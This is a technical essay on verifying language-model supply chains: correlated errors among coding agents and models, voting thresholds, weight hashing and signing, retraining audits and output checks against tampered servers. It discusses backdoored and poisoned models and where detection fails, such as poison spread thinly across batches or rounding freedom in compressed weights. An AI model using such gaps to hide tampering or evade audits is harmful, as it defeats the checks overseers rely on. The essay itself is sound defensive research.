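AI has made extra versions easy to produce, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. The agents used 23 language models and wrote in Python, Rust or Pascal, for a total of 69 combinations of agent system, model and language. Each combination made one attempt, and 48 of the attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

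On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes, and the worst failed 10,469 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The main fault was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

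Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times on average. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs, and the worst group failed only 419 times.

The averages make voting look better than it was, because one very bad program accounts for most of the improvement. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average. The remaining failures fit the explanation that 18 programs share one fault affecting the same 419 inputs. A random group of three contains at least two of those programs 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is 131, the average that Ron and colleagues report. If this is right, a program picked at random has the shared fault 37.5% of the time, and a vote among three still gives the wrong result on those inputs 31% of the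 time. Voting removed nearly all the errors found in only one program but few of the shared ones.

None of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed, so using only Codex would have worked even better than voting. But Ron and colleagues could know this only because they had a reference program to check against.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

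Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues also found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for those similarities. Replacing a weak reference model with a strong one will reduce its errors, but those that remain are more likely to match the component's.

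In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers. The marker overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the marker's own company.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. At that level, averaging three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The figure probably overstates what the models have in common, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without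 sharing any false belief.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote of many models less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

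The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the majority vote beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help. The vote lost to the best model partly because weak models' answers counted as much as strong models' answers. An organisation that knows which model is best for its questions should use that model. Otherwise, the vote is a better choice than a model picked at random. Some of the shared failures came from the questions. Several of the hardest asked about a document that the models hadn't received, and one contained a misprint. A faulty question is a common cause of failure, like a false reading from a shared monitoring service, and choosing different models would not remove it.

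### Allowing for honest copies that are wrong

None of these programs or models was compromised, so a count based only on f would treat them all as sound. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the count to voters that follow the rules but judge wrongly. They add two numbers to f:

- e is the largest number of honest voters that will approve the same bad proposal.
- u is the largest number of honest voters that will fail to support a good one, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late.

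Suppose that at most f of the n voters are faulty, at most e honest voters wrongly approve a bad proposal, and at most u honest voters wrongly reject a good one. An organisation estimates e and u at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. Within these limits, a bad proposal can collect at most f + e approvals, so the approval threshold k must be at least f + e + 1. A good proposal will get at least n − f − u approvals, so k can't be higher than that. Together these conditions require at least 2f + e + u + 1 voters, or 2f + 1 if honest voters never err.

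He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven voters, one of which may be compromised. If all seven are clones of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. The approval threshold k must then be 7 to keep out bad proposals, but a good proposal is guaranteed only four approvals, so no threshold works. For a mixture of three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a single verifier could set k at 4 or 5. If several parties must avoid contradictory decisions, k must also exceed (n + f)/2, which is 4 here, so only 5 works.

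Where seven clones are not enough, ten probably would not be either, although the formula seems to suggest they would. The three extra clones would probably make the same mistake as the first seven, so e would grow along with n. He and Yu prove the general point behind the 2% floor: if one event makes enough clones to reach the threshold approve the same bad proposal, the risk of accepting it is at least the probability of that event, however many clones vote.

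An organisation could avoid estimating e separately by treating every honest mistake as a compromise. This is safe but requires more voters. Parties that must reach the same decision would then need 3(f + e) + 1 voters, or ten for the mixed group, while He and Yu's conditions require only six.

### Can anyone measure these numbers?

The cut is the easiest to obtain, since the team can ask each holder where its file came from and who runs the machine. It can be wrong if the list of causes is incomplete, or if holders don't know the answers or lie. When a model is available only through a company's service, outsiders usually can't inspect its training data or find out which earlier model it was built on. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They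 knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a team relying on public information would have counted them as separate.

To estimate e, an organisation has to give the whole group many tasks with known answers and record how many voters approve each bad answer. Figures for pairs of models, such as those of Kim and colleagues, are not enough. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

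To show with 95% confidence that a group fails together on fewer than 2% of tasks, an organisation needs 149 tasks without a joint failure. For 0.1% it needs about 3,000, and for one in a million about three million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

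Even a large sample describes only the tasks in it. An attacker can look for inputs on which the voters err together, and those inputs may be very rare in ordinary work. The estimate also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest that it typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if any voter's model, software or sources change. They give a method for estimating e and u but have not yet applied it to real models.

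The 2% chance of a tampered upload is even harder to estimate, because no set of test tasks can measure how likely someone is to break into a hub. The team has to guess, and the guess largely determines the total risk. With seven copies, a guess of 0.5% gives a total risk of 0.8%, and a guess of 5% gives 5.3%.

The team can act on the cut without knowing any of these probabilities. If the team finds that one upload reaches enough copies to decide the result, further research won't raise the cut, and the remedy is to find a copy that came by another route. A cut of 3 is less conclusive, because the team may later discover a shared supplier that reduces it to 1.

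## Comparing weights: hashes, signatures and independent retraining

The team has three sources for its file check: the public hub; the university laboratory, which has a disk from the developer; and the sister company, which downloaded from the developer's own site. No cause on the team's list connects any two of them, so they are enough for f = 1.

### The file check, step by step

1. The team names the exact release and asks each holder for a hash of every file in the package, including the tokenizer, settings and code. It also specifies the hash function and the chunk size, since sound copies hashed in different ways give different results.
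2. Each holder computes the hashes from the files on its own disk and sends them by a route that doesn't pass through the hub. A holder who copies a hash from the hub's web page is only repeating the hub's answer, so the team should count the two as one source.
3. The team accepts a hash once two holders (f + 1) report it, because at least one of them must have a sound copy.
4. The team then hashes the package it received, on the machine that will run the model.
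5. If the hashes match, the check is over. If they don't, the team looks for the part that differs.

A single hash of a 54-gigabyte file can't help with the last step, because it doesn't show where two files differ. The team should hash the file in chunks and combine the results in a Merkle tree, a simpler relative of the tree in Castro and Liskov's system. As Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry*, a program hashes each chunk separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With one-megabyte chunks, the team's file gives 54,000 hashes, then 27,000, then 13,500, and only the root remains after 16 rounds of pairing.

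To find a bad chunk, the team starts at the root that the holders agreed on and works down the tree, as Castro and Liskov's joining server does. It reaches the chunk after 16 steps, using 1,024 bytes of hashes. A plain list of all 54,000 chunk hashes would take only 1.7 megabytes, so the tree saves little when checking one file once. It is more useful for checking a single chunk, since 16 hashes are enough to connect that chunk to the root.

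The pattern of differences can suggest the cause. One bad chunk suggests a disk or transfer error, and the team can fetch that megabyte again. If every chunk differs, the file is probably another version or another format. Tampering can produce either pattern. If the 5.4 million weights altered by a backdoor like Pillar Security and Fujitsu's were spread evenly, all 54,000 chunks would differ, with 100 altered weights in each. If they were packed together, they would fit into 11 chunks. The team should save a copy of the altered file before repairing it, because someone may need to find out how the change got in.

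Hashing is fast enough to repeat. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If those weights were 32-bit numbers, the team's file would take just under four minutes at the same speed. Their system hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) as they load, up to 269 times faster than their baseline. They want a check before every use because insiders can alter a file after it arrives, and they mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

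### What a signature and a public log add

If the developer has signed the release, one sound copy is enough. The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a manifest and one signature over the whole manifest. The manifest lists every file in the package with its hash. To verify a model, a program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

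The manifest should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole package and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, open model hubs rarely do this.

The team also needs the right public key. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, so the team should get the certificate another way or keep one from an earlier release.

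Many developers would rather not guard a signing key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them prove their identity through an existing account, such as an email address or a GitHub workflow. It then issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model, and the developer discards the key. The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that signs and verifies models this way, also checks that the signature appears in the log.

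The log lets a developer discover signatures that someone else made in its name, such as a thief's signature on an altered model. This works only if someone checks the log, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for their own identity. A thief with the developer's identity can still log a second model beside the first, and a user who receives the second will find a valid signature and a valid log entry. Google, which helped to develop the software, therefore overstates the log's protection when it claims that the log rules out showing different users different models.

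Sigstore had a serious flaw until 22 November 2026, when its maintainers fixed it on the same day Chainguard reported it. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an attacker who stole a single identity token could have forged signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message, and the way it handled timestamps let the attacker keep using the certificate after it expired. Anyone who verifies models with Sigstore should check that their software includes the fix.

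Even without such flaws, a signature relies on one key (or account) and one build process, so in He and Yu's terms the cut is 1. In September 2026 someone used a software maintainer's account for 105 minutes to publish a malicious version of a package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the version carried a valid signed record of its origin, which is still in Sigstore's log. The security company CloudSEK commented, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." A month earlier, a worm that began with one stolen account spread to more than 1,280 packages, and SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* notes that the first poisoned versions also carried valid signed records. These were ordinary software packages, but a developer who signs models through an account runs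 the same risk.

Some hubs may sign models on the developer's behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Google's hub Kaggle, in which the hub confirms the uploader's identity and signs the model during the upload. This is convenient and makes it harder to impersonate a developer, but it doesn't protect against a compromised hub, which could sign an altered model in any user's name.

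The team should compare hashes even when the weights are signed. Suppose a thief with the developer's signing key signs an altered version of the July release in September and replaces the file on the hub. The laboratory's disk still holds the July file, so the team sees two validly signed hashes for one release and knows it must ask the developer which is right.

A signature is also useless if nobody checks it. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 programs that download and install software would detect malicious code added by a compromised repository. Although signatures were common, only two programs verified the integrity of every package.

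### Equal models with unequal hashes

Before the team treats a mismatch as tampering, it should try to convert both files to a common form.

**File format.** Two files can hold the same 27 billion numbers but have different hashes because their headers differ, the numbers are in a different order, or the files are split into a different number of parts. To compare the weights themselves, the team reads each named block from both files, sorts the blocks by name, writes the numbers in one agreed format and hashes the result. This changes no weight, so identical models give identical hashes. The other files in the package still need their own check. Sigstore's software can hash only files and parts of files, so the team would need its own script. It should run the script on an isolated machine, since loading a file in pickle, an older Python format, can execute code hidden in it. *Anatomy of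 a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Hugging Face developed the safetensors format in 2022 and made it the default in place of pickle in 2023.

Hashing each layer separately also lets the team check models that were deliberately modified. If a supplier says it fine-tuned only the last few layers, the team can confirm that the other layers still match the original.

Converting weights from 16 bits to 32 loses no information, so the team can convert them back and compare. Converting them to 4 bits loses information. For example, if the 4-bit format could store only multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 would become 0.2, and nobody could recover the original weights from the compressed file. The team can instead compress a trusted 16-bit copy in the same way and compare the two 4-bit files. This requires the same program, version and settings, and the same sample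 texts if the program uses any to tune the compression.

If a host won't say how it compressed the model, the team can only check that each 4-bit weight is close to the original. Some legitimate methods round a weight to the farther of the two neighbouring 4-bit values because that reduces the error in the output. A check that allows for this must accept 0.3 as well as 0.2 for a weight of 0.234. An attacker can then choose between two values for nearly every one of the model's 27 billion weights, which leaves a lot of room to change its behaviour.

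Reordering the neurons within a layer of a neural network changes the stored weights but not what the network calculates, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first multiplies the input by 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. The second multiplies the input by 5, and the next layer multiplies the result by 7, then adds the two products. Listing the second neuron first changes the stored weights from 2, 5 and 3, 7 to 5, 2 and 7, 3, but the sum stays the same. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 35,000 digits.

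The team can undo a plain reordering by sorting each layer's neurons by their incoming weights and moving the outgoing weights to match. But other changes to the weights also leave the function the same. In many networks, someone can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out. In the attention layers of a language model, they can multiply one block of weights by a matrix and the next block by its inverse. Sorting doesn't undo these changes, and rounding means they cancel only approximately, so the hashes will differ whatever the team does. Storing or copying a model never causes such changes, so a holder whose file differs in this way should be able to explain why. Asking for the original file is usually simpler than reconstructing it.

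When no common form exists, software can still estimate whether two models are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a toolkit that Cisco released for this purpose in April 2026. It compares the models' architectures first and then, if necessary, features of the weights such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent each token. These relationships survive fine-tuning, so they are good evidence that two models share an origin. They don't reliably reveal tampering, because Paxton-Fear's poisoned model would still look like a close relative of the original.

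### Rebuilding a compiler to check it

To find corruption from before the release, someone has to check the training itself. Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. A corrupted compiler can insert hidden code into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. The compiler's source code then looks clean, but recompiling it with the corrupted compiler reproduces the corruption. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this attack in 1974, and Ken Thompson made it famous ten years later.

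Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect it. Suppose the developers of compiler A publish its source code and an executable, which they say they made by having A compile its own source. The check needs a second compiler, T, that comes from somewhere else:

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result has different bytes from the published executable, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source code specifies.
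2. Use that result to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the published executable, bit for bit.

If the published executable is uncorrupted, the compiler from step 1 and the original work the same way, so they turn the same source into the same bytes. If it is corrupted, it contains hidden code that step 2 would not have produced, so the files differ. Wheeler proved this formally and tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The method detected the corruption.

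The method depends on A being deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. T can be slow, and can even be malicious, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this one job. Wheeler explains that Knight and Leveson's finding about shared mistakes is no objection to the method, because their programs had to be right on a million inputs, while T has to translate only one piece of source code correctly. Two compilers are also very unlikely to acquire the same hidden code by accident. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is malicious.

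For a model, the source would be the training data, the training code and the settings, including the starting weights. The compiler would be the software and hardware that turn these into trained weights. An independent party would retrain the model from the same source on different equipment and compare the resulting weights.

The comparison with compilers fails in two ways. First, Wheeler's second compilation removes the differences between compilers, since step 1 only has to produce a program that behaves correctly. Training has no such second step, so any difference between two machines' arithmetic changes the weights, and the more independent the equipment is, the harder it is to get a bit-for-bit match. Second, a person can read a compiler's source code, but nobody can read all the text that a large language model learns from. If the declared data included the 250 documents from Anthropic's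 experiment, honest retraining would reproduce the backdoor.

### Repeating a training run exactly

Two GPUs of different types may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sum differently. During training, these tiny differences feed into every later step and grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how two parties with different GPUs can still arrive at exactly the same weights. The trainer and the auditor both do each calculation at a higher precision than the model needs, 64 bits instead of 32, and then round the result. This usually removes the difference, but sometimes the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to three decimal places, and the trainer's GPU gives 0.12449999 while the auditor's gives 0.12450001, the trainer gets 0.124 and the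 auditor gets 0.125.

The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies those decisions. Copying can fail when a result is already very close to a rounded value. For example, if the trainer rounds 0.12500001 down to 0.125, an auditor who has 0.12499999 and also rounds down gets 0.124. In these cases, the trainer logs an instruction not to copy the rounding direction, and the auditor rounds normally.

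Srivastava and colleagues tested this with every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types. They trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. In both cases the trainer and auditor ended with identical weights, which rounding without the log had failed to produce. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 values in each training step, but the trainer had to log millions because it couldn't predict which ones would need correcting.

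| Cost per training step | Image classifier | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer, with log | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Size of compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

Both parties hash the weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the training was as declared. If not, they can search the tree for the first point of disagreement and show it to a judge. Because the judge can verify a complaint, one honest auditor can expose a false run. If at most f auditors are dishonest, f + 1 are therefore enough. Cryptographic proofs of training need no trusted auditor but are much slower. One took 22 minutes for a single step on a small image model, while Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds for a similar task.

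The log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom, because the auditor will follow a false rounding decision near a boundary. With n such decisions, the trainer can choose among 2^n slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since all of those models come from the declared data. Their argument seems right for the few corrections they observed, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

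Scale is the bigger obstacle. The team's model has about 230 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its developer would have trained it on many GPUs at once, which the method doesn't yet cover. Even for GPT-2, 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 terabytes of logs. The auditor also has to pay for more compute than a whole training run uses.

### Checking one training step at a time

An auditor can save money by checking individual steps and only part of the model. In each step, the trainer takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose a procedure called Proof-of-Training-Steps to catch a trainer who declares a clean batch but secretly uses a poisoned one:

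1. The trainer hands over the weights from before and after the step, the batch it claims to have used, and the settings.
2. The auditor starts from the earlier weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers.
3. The auditor measures the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's, by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
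4. If the distance exceeds a limit, the auditor rejects the step. The limit comes from the variation between repeated honest runs.

The auditor can leave the earlier layers unchanged for a single step without distorting the result, because each layer's update depends on the weights from before that step. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's do not, so the comparison gets worse. Seddik and colleagues found this when they tried up to four steps.

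They tested four small language models, with about 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, checking the last layer alone revealed the attack when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, it worked only when at least 50% was poisoned. This gap is dangerous because with 25% of the batch poisoned, the trigger already made Llama refuse legitimate requests 88% of the time. Checking a few more layers improved detection, and in Falcon-3-1B the extra layers held only 3.7% of the parameters. The check was up to three times as fast as the training step. Trainers who hid up to three additional poisoned steps were easier to catch, since the hidden steps moved the weights further.

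An auditor doesn't have to check every step. If it checks a random tenth of them, and each check takes a third as much compute as a training step, the audit takes about 3% as much compute as the training run. A trainer who poisons 10 steps then has a 65% chance of being caught, and one who poisons 44 has a 99% chance. These figures assume that checking a poisoned step always reveals the poisoning, and that the trainer can't predict which steps the auditor will check.

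The published results don't justify that confidence for large models. Seddik and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and their method requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware. They also tested only heavy poisoning. An attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 batches of 1,000 poisons only 0.1% of each batch, a hundredth of the lowest rate they tested. Exact repetition would reveal even one substituted document, but it takes far more computation.

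### Why the random seed has to match

Training begins with random weights and usually processes the examples in random order. A random number generator determines both, starting from a number called the seed. An auditor who retrains on the same data with a different seed gets a model that may be just as good but has different weights throughout.

Part of the difference is the order of the neurons. The neuron that does a particular job may be number 12 in one model and number 4,071 in the other, so subtracting one file from the other compares unrelated weights. Reordering the neurons can't solve this, because the two runs have also learned somewhat different things. Even after the best possible matching, the weights still differ, and a job that one neuron does in the first model may be divided among several in the second.

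Srivastava and colleagues found that training on a different type of GPU moved the weights by a distance of 1.1 on average, while taking the same data in a different order moved them by 133.2, about 120 times as far. A distance limit loose enough to accept any order an honest developer might have used would also accept a great deal of tampering. An auditor who wants to compare weights therefore needs the developer's seed as well as its data. Without the seed, retraining produces a separately trained model, which the auditor can compare with the component only by behaviour.

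## Comparing the outputs of copies of one model

Even when the hashes match, the team still has to compare the new server's answers with a copy's. We assume for now that the team trusts this copy, since combining assessments from several copies is harder when some may be deliberately false. Answers from sound servers differ slightly, so the team first needs to know how much difference is normal.

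### Why identical weights give different answers

As in training, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, because the computer rounds after each one. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together, as a batch, and divides the sums among the GPU's cores in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The team's question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that servers give varying answers. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU,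 gave exactly the same result every time, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

Using a different type of GPU, a different software version, or four GPUs instead of one also changes the order. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) add that other people's requests can influence which of these sub-networks handle the team's tokens.

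Random sampling is a separate cause of differences between outputs. At temperatures above 0, two servers draw tokens with different random numbers, so they produce different texts even if their probabilities are identical. Using the same seed on both servers can prevent this.

At temperature 0 the server always takes the most likely token, so rounding can change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Long answers contain enough near-ties for this to happen often. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two responses differ, the model generates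 each later token from different preceding text, so they diverge further.

The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs would have matched less than 8% of the time. A team that required identical texts would reject nearly every server that was working correctly.

### Making sound servers agree exactly

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To add 1,000 terms, for example, an ordinary kernel might use four groups of 250 to occupy four cores, but divide the terms differently when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel would always use three groups of 256 and one of 232. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with such kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

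Deterministic inference is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation.

By late 2026 the two main open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, both offered repeatable outputs as an option, turned off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, but it runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and vLLM's developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to give each request its own seed, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above 0 as well. vLLM's *Reproducibility* warns that results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

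If the new server and the copy meet these conditions, the team can return to requiring exact agreement. It can hash the answers as it hashed the files, and the rule of 2f + 1 copies applies again. Even one differing token then means that something is wrong, though it may only be a setting.

But exact agreement requires every copy to use the same engine and the same type of GPU, so a fault in either could affect all the copies in the same way. It therefore makes sense to compare the server with one copy that has an identical set-up, where any difference counts, and with another that uses different software, where the team has to allow some tolerance. The team will need a tolerance anyway for hosts that won't accept the slower mode.

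### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Comparing two finished texts wastes most of the information in them, because everything after the first difference is hard to interpret. The team can avoid this by replaying the server's answer, which means feeding the prompt and the whole answer into the trusted copy. The copy then calculates which token it would have produced at each position, given the server's preceding tokens, so a difference at token 103 doesn't affect the comparison at token 104. Replaying an answer can also be three to five times as fast as generating one, because the model processes all the positions at once.

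Karvonen and colleagues use replay in a method called Token-DiFR. It relies on the way most serving software draws a token. The model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The software adds a random number to each logit, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Two machines with the same seed add the same random numbers, so they can disagree only if their logits differ. The check has five steps:

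1. The server answers a prompt using a seed that the team knows.
2. The team replays the answer on the trusted copy and gets the logits for every position.
3. At each position, it generates the random numbers from the seed, multiplies them by the temperature and adds them to the logits.
4. It subtracts the total for the token that the server reported from the highest total. The result is the score for that position.
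5. It averages the scores over many positions and compares the average with a limit, which it has set from runs known to be sound.

Take the position where the Feynman texts split, with invented numbers and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queens | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| New | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Far | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The trusted copy would choose "Queens". If the server also reported "Queens", the score is 0. If it reported "New", the score is 5.3 − 5.2 = 0.1, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it reported "Far", the score is 2.2, which rounding could hardly explain. Only about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9 in a sound run of Llama 3.1 8B.

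Sometimes the server reports a token that the trusted copy would have excluded, because the sampling settings allow only the most likely ones. The score is then infinite, so the team caps all scores at a fixed maximum. In the experiments, a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

### How many tokens are enough?

The simplest check ignores the sizes of the scores and counts mismatches. Suppose a sound server disagrees with the trusted copy on 2% of tokens and a corrupted one on 5%, and the team wants at most a 1% chance of each kind of error, false rejection and false acceptance. In n independent tokens, the sound server produces 0.02n mismatches on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 × n), and the corrupted one 0.05n, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × n). A normal distribution has 1% of its area more than 2.326 standard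 deviations above the mean, and the same below. So the limit must lie 2.326 standard deviations above the sound average and 2.326 below the corrupted one, which gives

n = (2.326 × (0.140 + 0.218) / 0.03)² ≈ 770.

In 770 tokens, the team expects about 15 mismatches from a sound server and 38 or 39 from a corrupted one, and it should reject the server if it finds 25 or more. Tokens from one answer are not fully independent, since one difficult passage can contain several near-ties, so the team should spread its sample over many prompts and collect more than 770 tokens.

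The number rises steeply as the two rates get closer. If the corrupted server mismatched on 3% of tokens instead of 5%, the team would need about 5,200. Karvonen and colleagues measured the actual rates for several models, using a trusted copy running in vLLM on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The table gives the share of tokens that matched for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

| Server being checked | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
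| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, same GPU type and software | 99% | 99.9% |
| Sound, older GPU type (A100) | 99% | 97% |
| Sound, HuggingFace software instead of vLLM | 99% | 95% |
| Cache for earlier tokens stored at 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

For the Llama model, hardware and software make almost no difference to the mismatch rate. The rate is 1% for a sound server and 8% for one with 4-bit weights, so about 150 tokens are enough to tell them apart. The Qwen model is much harder to check. The rate is 3% for a sound A100 server and 4% for one with an 8-bit cache, so telling them apart takes about 7,300 tokens. A sound server running HuggingFace's software mismatches more often than the one with the 8-bit cache, so the team could not accept the first and reject the second by counting mismatches, however large the sample.

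Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model is nearly certain of the next token at most positions. Only positions where it is less certain provide evidence, so open-ended prompts should give more evidence per token than arithmetic prompts.

Measuring the size of each mismatch helps because rounding mostly changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, while corruption can make the server choose a token that is well behind. When the Qwen model ran correctly on four H200s instead of one, about 2% of its tokens mismatched, but only about 1% scored above 0.1. If nine-tenths of the corrupted server's mismatches score above 0.1, they make up 4.5% of its tokens. By counting only these larger mismatches, the team has to distinguish 1% from 4.5% instead of 2% from 5%, which takes about 420 tokens instead of 770. Averaging the capped scores makes fuller use of mismatch size, since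 a score of 2 then counts for more than a score of 0.2.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights in the Qwen model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no limit on the rate of false alarms. If the team is willing to reject at most 1% of sound servers, it needs closer to 1,000 tokens.

The results also depend on which servers the team accepts as sound. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the researchers set the limit from several GPU arrangements together, the method could not detect that error in the Qwen model even with 10,000 tokens. They left the HuggingFace runs out of this group because those runs differed as much as runs with an 8-bit cache, which they considered too much to accept as noise. Another team could reasonably tolerate more or less difference.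 The team should run the trusted copy on the same GPU type and software as the server where it can, so that it can set a tight limit.

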